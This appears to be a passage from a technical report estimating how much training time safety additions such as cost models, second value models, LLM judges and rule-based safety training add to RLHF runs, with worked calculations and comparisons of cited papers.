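The time each stage takes gives a rough estimate of how much a safety judge or constraint would lengthen training. *How Fast Can Reward Models Score?* (Pulipaka, Katta and Peddireddy, 2026) cites a split in which generation takes at least 85% of a step and the update about 10%. The figures come from a 2023 paper by Youshao Xiao and colleagues that used DeepSpeed-Chat, and they do not list scoring separately. If a step takes 100 seconds, at most 5 remain for scoring and everything else, so doubling all of that would lengthen the step by 5%. A cost model should add less, since PPO already needs three scoring passes, by the reward, reference and value models. One more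 pass of the same size would add about 1.7 seconds.

The split is very different in an example from Sheng and colleagues' HybridFlow, where generating with the policy and training it took 58.9% of the step time, and the other models and any overhead took 41.1%. The 41.1% includes three scoring passes and the value model's training, which takes about as much arithmetic as three more passes. If the equivalent of six passes accounts for all of the 41.1%, each pass takes 6.9% of the step time, and adding a cost model's pass would take the same amount of time.

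### Training a second value model

The estimate rises sharply if the run also trains a second value model to predict cost. The textbook *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes separate critics for reward and cost as the usual arrangement, and PKU-Alignment's training script follows it. Their predictions can be combined using the latest λ, whereas a single critic that predicted reward minus λ times cost would become outdated whenever λ changed.

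A second value model needs its own scoring pass and training. The table adds both to the two splits above. For the first split, the existing value model is assumed to take half of the 10-second update.

| Addition to PPO | If generation takes 85% of a step | With HybridFlow's split |
|---|---|---|
| Cost model | 1.7% | 6.9% |
| Second value model | 6.7% | 27.4% |
| Both | 8.3% | 34.3% |

These figures are also based on the assumption that all the models are the same size and take turns on the same GPUs, and they leave out the time needed to train the cost model before the run starts. Even so, they show that adding one more model can mean an increase of 2% or 34%, depending mostly on whether a second value model is trained and how quickly the framework does everything else.

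*The Flip Side of RLHF* (2026) reports measurements for a similar addition to training, although not for a safety method. It compares ordinary GRPO with a version that also keeps training the reward model during the run. On four A100 GPUs, updating the reward model raised training time from 26 to 29 hours, or 12%, and peak memory from 50 to 62 GB. The 12% increase falls between the table's two estimates for a second value model.

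Faster scoring software would save little time when generating responses takes up most of a training run. Pulipaka and colleagues reduced the median time to score a response on a laptop GPU from 57.2 to 19.0 milliseconds by compiling the reward model with a standard PyTorch feature. If scoring takes 5% of a training step, tripling its speed shortens the step by 3.3%.

### Judges that write before they score

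The estimates above are for a scoring model that reads the response once and returns a number. Some developers instead use a language model that writes an assessment before it gives a score or picks the better of two responses. This judge must generate text one token at a time, as the policy does.

In *IRPM*, Song, Xie and colleagues (2026) timed three scoring models built from the same 32-billion-parameter model. One returned a number directly. RM-R1, an earlier judge, compared responses in pairs. Their own judge, IRPM, wrote a critique of each response and scored it individually. All three then supplied rewards for the same reinforcement learning task. The last column assumes all the GPUs stayed in use, with 8 for training the scoring model and 16 for the reinforcement learning.

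| Scoring model | Its own training | Reinforcement learning | Scoring per step | Total GPU-hours |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Number only | 21 h | 38 h | 133 s | 776 |
| RM-R1, pairs | 60 h | 108 h | 560 s | 2,208 |
| IRPM, one at a time | 82 h | 47 h | 210 s | 1,408 |

Scoring responses individually instead of in pairs cut the reinforcement learning stage from 108 hours to 47. IRPM took 22 hours longer to train than RM-R1, so the first run saved 39 hours overall. Each later run with the same judge would save the full 61 hours. The number-only model still used the fewest GPU-hours, about half as many as IRPM.

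These timings also show that scoring can take up a large part of a step. If everything else took the same time in all three runs, the differences between them imply roughly 420 to 630 steps. At 133 seconds per step, scoring with the number-only model would then take 40% to 60% of that run's 38 hours. The scoring model here had 32 billion parameters and the policy only 7 billion, so the 5% estimate would have been far too low.

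Song and colleagues found that the policy trained with IRPM scored higher on a general knowledge and reasoning test than one trained with a published model that outputs only a number. They also report that IRPM beat RM-R1 when IRPM scored each response four times, but at that setting it saved no computation compared with a pairwise judge. They did not test whether any of the trained policies produced fewer harmful outputs.

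In *RRC*, Wang, Zhu and colleagues (2026) report a smaller increase in training time. Training took 8.2 hours with a number-only reward model and between 10.5 and 15.2 hours with judges. The team ran eight copies of the judge in parallel and overlapped scoring with training. Their best policy took 11.8 hours to train and won 41.3% of comparisons on a chat test, against 33.2% with the number-only model.

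That version compared each response with eight reference answers written in advance, while a slower version compared the policy's responses with each other. The paper attributes the saving to fewer comparisons, but its settings imply more. Comparing eight responses with eight references takes 64 comparisons, while comparing eight responses with each other takes only 28. The faster version must be faster for another reason, so another team should time both before choosing.

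A language model can also judge responses without generating text. For each response, Han's scorer computed the probability of each possible answer to a fixed question, such as whether the response gave real help with a harmful request. This avoids slow generation, but the scorer estimated refusals poorly, which shows that a judge that uses little compute may need correction before it can be used to enforce a limit.

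### Training on written safety rules

Some safety methods start from written rules instead of people's rankings. In constitutional training, which Anthropic introduced in 2022, models use a list of principles to criticise and revise answers and to choose the less harmful of two answers. In deliberative alignment, which OpenAI introduced in 2024, a model learns to reason about a written safety policy before it answers. Both methods replace some human labelling with generated text, so their cost should depend on how much text the models write.

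Safety rules themselves should add little compute to training. For example, IRPM's instructions include a rule that any harmful response must score between 0 and 1 out of 10. Such a rule makes the judge's prompt slightly longer, but a model processes its prompt all at once. Asking for a longer critique would add much more compute.

The time needed for safety training also depends heavily on the type of training. *Safety Mid-Training* (2026) describes a method that adds safety training before the usual fine-tuning. On a machine with four GPUs and a 4-billion-parameter model, one fine-tuning run took about 1.5 hours and a GRPO run of 5,000 steps took 17 to 19 hours, roughly 12 times as long. The paper attributes GRPO's longer training time to the several responses it generates for each prompt.

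*SAFEPATH* (2025) reports a much larger difference. It trains a reasoning model to begin with a fixed safety phrase of eight tokens and leaves the rest of the reasoning alone. On a 7-billion-parameter model, this took 4.1 minutes, compared with 509.5 minutes for training on direct refusals and 542.3 for SafeChain, which trains on safe responses that include reasoning. Direct refusal training also reduced accuracy on reasoning tests more than SAFEPATH did. Most of the difference in training time comes from the number of steps, since SAFEPATH needed only 100. The comparison does not show how safe the other two models would have been if their training had stopped much earlier.

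*Multilingual Safety Alignment via Self-Distillation* (2026) trained models with supervised fine-tuning, DPO and its own method for 30 minutes each on one GPU, then measured how often attacks succeeded in ten languages. Its own method, which generates text during training, did best at that time budget. The researchers acknowledge that they would need to test several budgets to claim how quickly a method reaches a given quality, and they left out the time needed to prepare the training responses. The comparison is still more useful to a developer than training times alone, because it measures safety after the same amount of training time.

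### Whether cheaper training leaves more for safety

Faster training could also help safety by making these methods affordable. Take the 100-second step in which generation takes 85 seconds, and suppose a new framework generates text three times as fast. The step now takes

85 ÷ 3 + 10 + 5 ≈ 43.3 seconds.

Adding a cost model and a second value model takes another 8.3 seconds, for a total of 51.7 seconds. The team could then train with a safety limit in about half the time it used to need without one. It could also use the time saved for another round of attack prompts, or for the extra run that Han's correction requires.

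The same calculation shows why the team might not do this. The added models still take 8.3 seconds, but that is now 19% of the step instead of 8%. The safety limit will look more than twice as burdensome as before to a team comparing the two options on its new framework, even though it adds the same amount of time.

Developers can also put the savings towards capability. Meta returned to online reinforcement learning to improve reasoning and coding, and the return coincided with a faster framework, but this does not show that Meta devoted fewer resources to safety. To find out whether efficiency gains help safety, researchers would need to know how much computation and staff time a developer gave to it before and after adopting a faster framework.

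Some safety costs do not fall when training gets faster. Dai and colleagues call the financial cost of their work "substantial", and describe this as typical of RLHF research. They kept 70 annotators from about 200 candidates, and their own researchers checked at least 10% of every batch of labels. A faster framework would not have shortened any of that work. If a language model replaces the annotators, faster software can make labelling cheaper, but the limit on harm is then only as reliable as that model.
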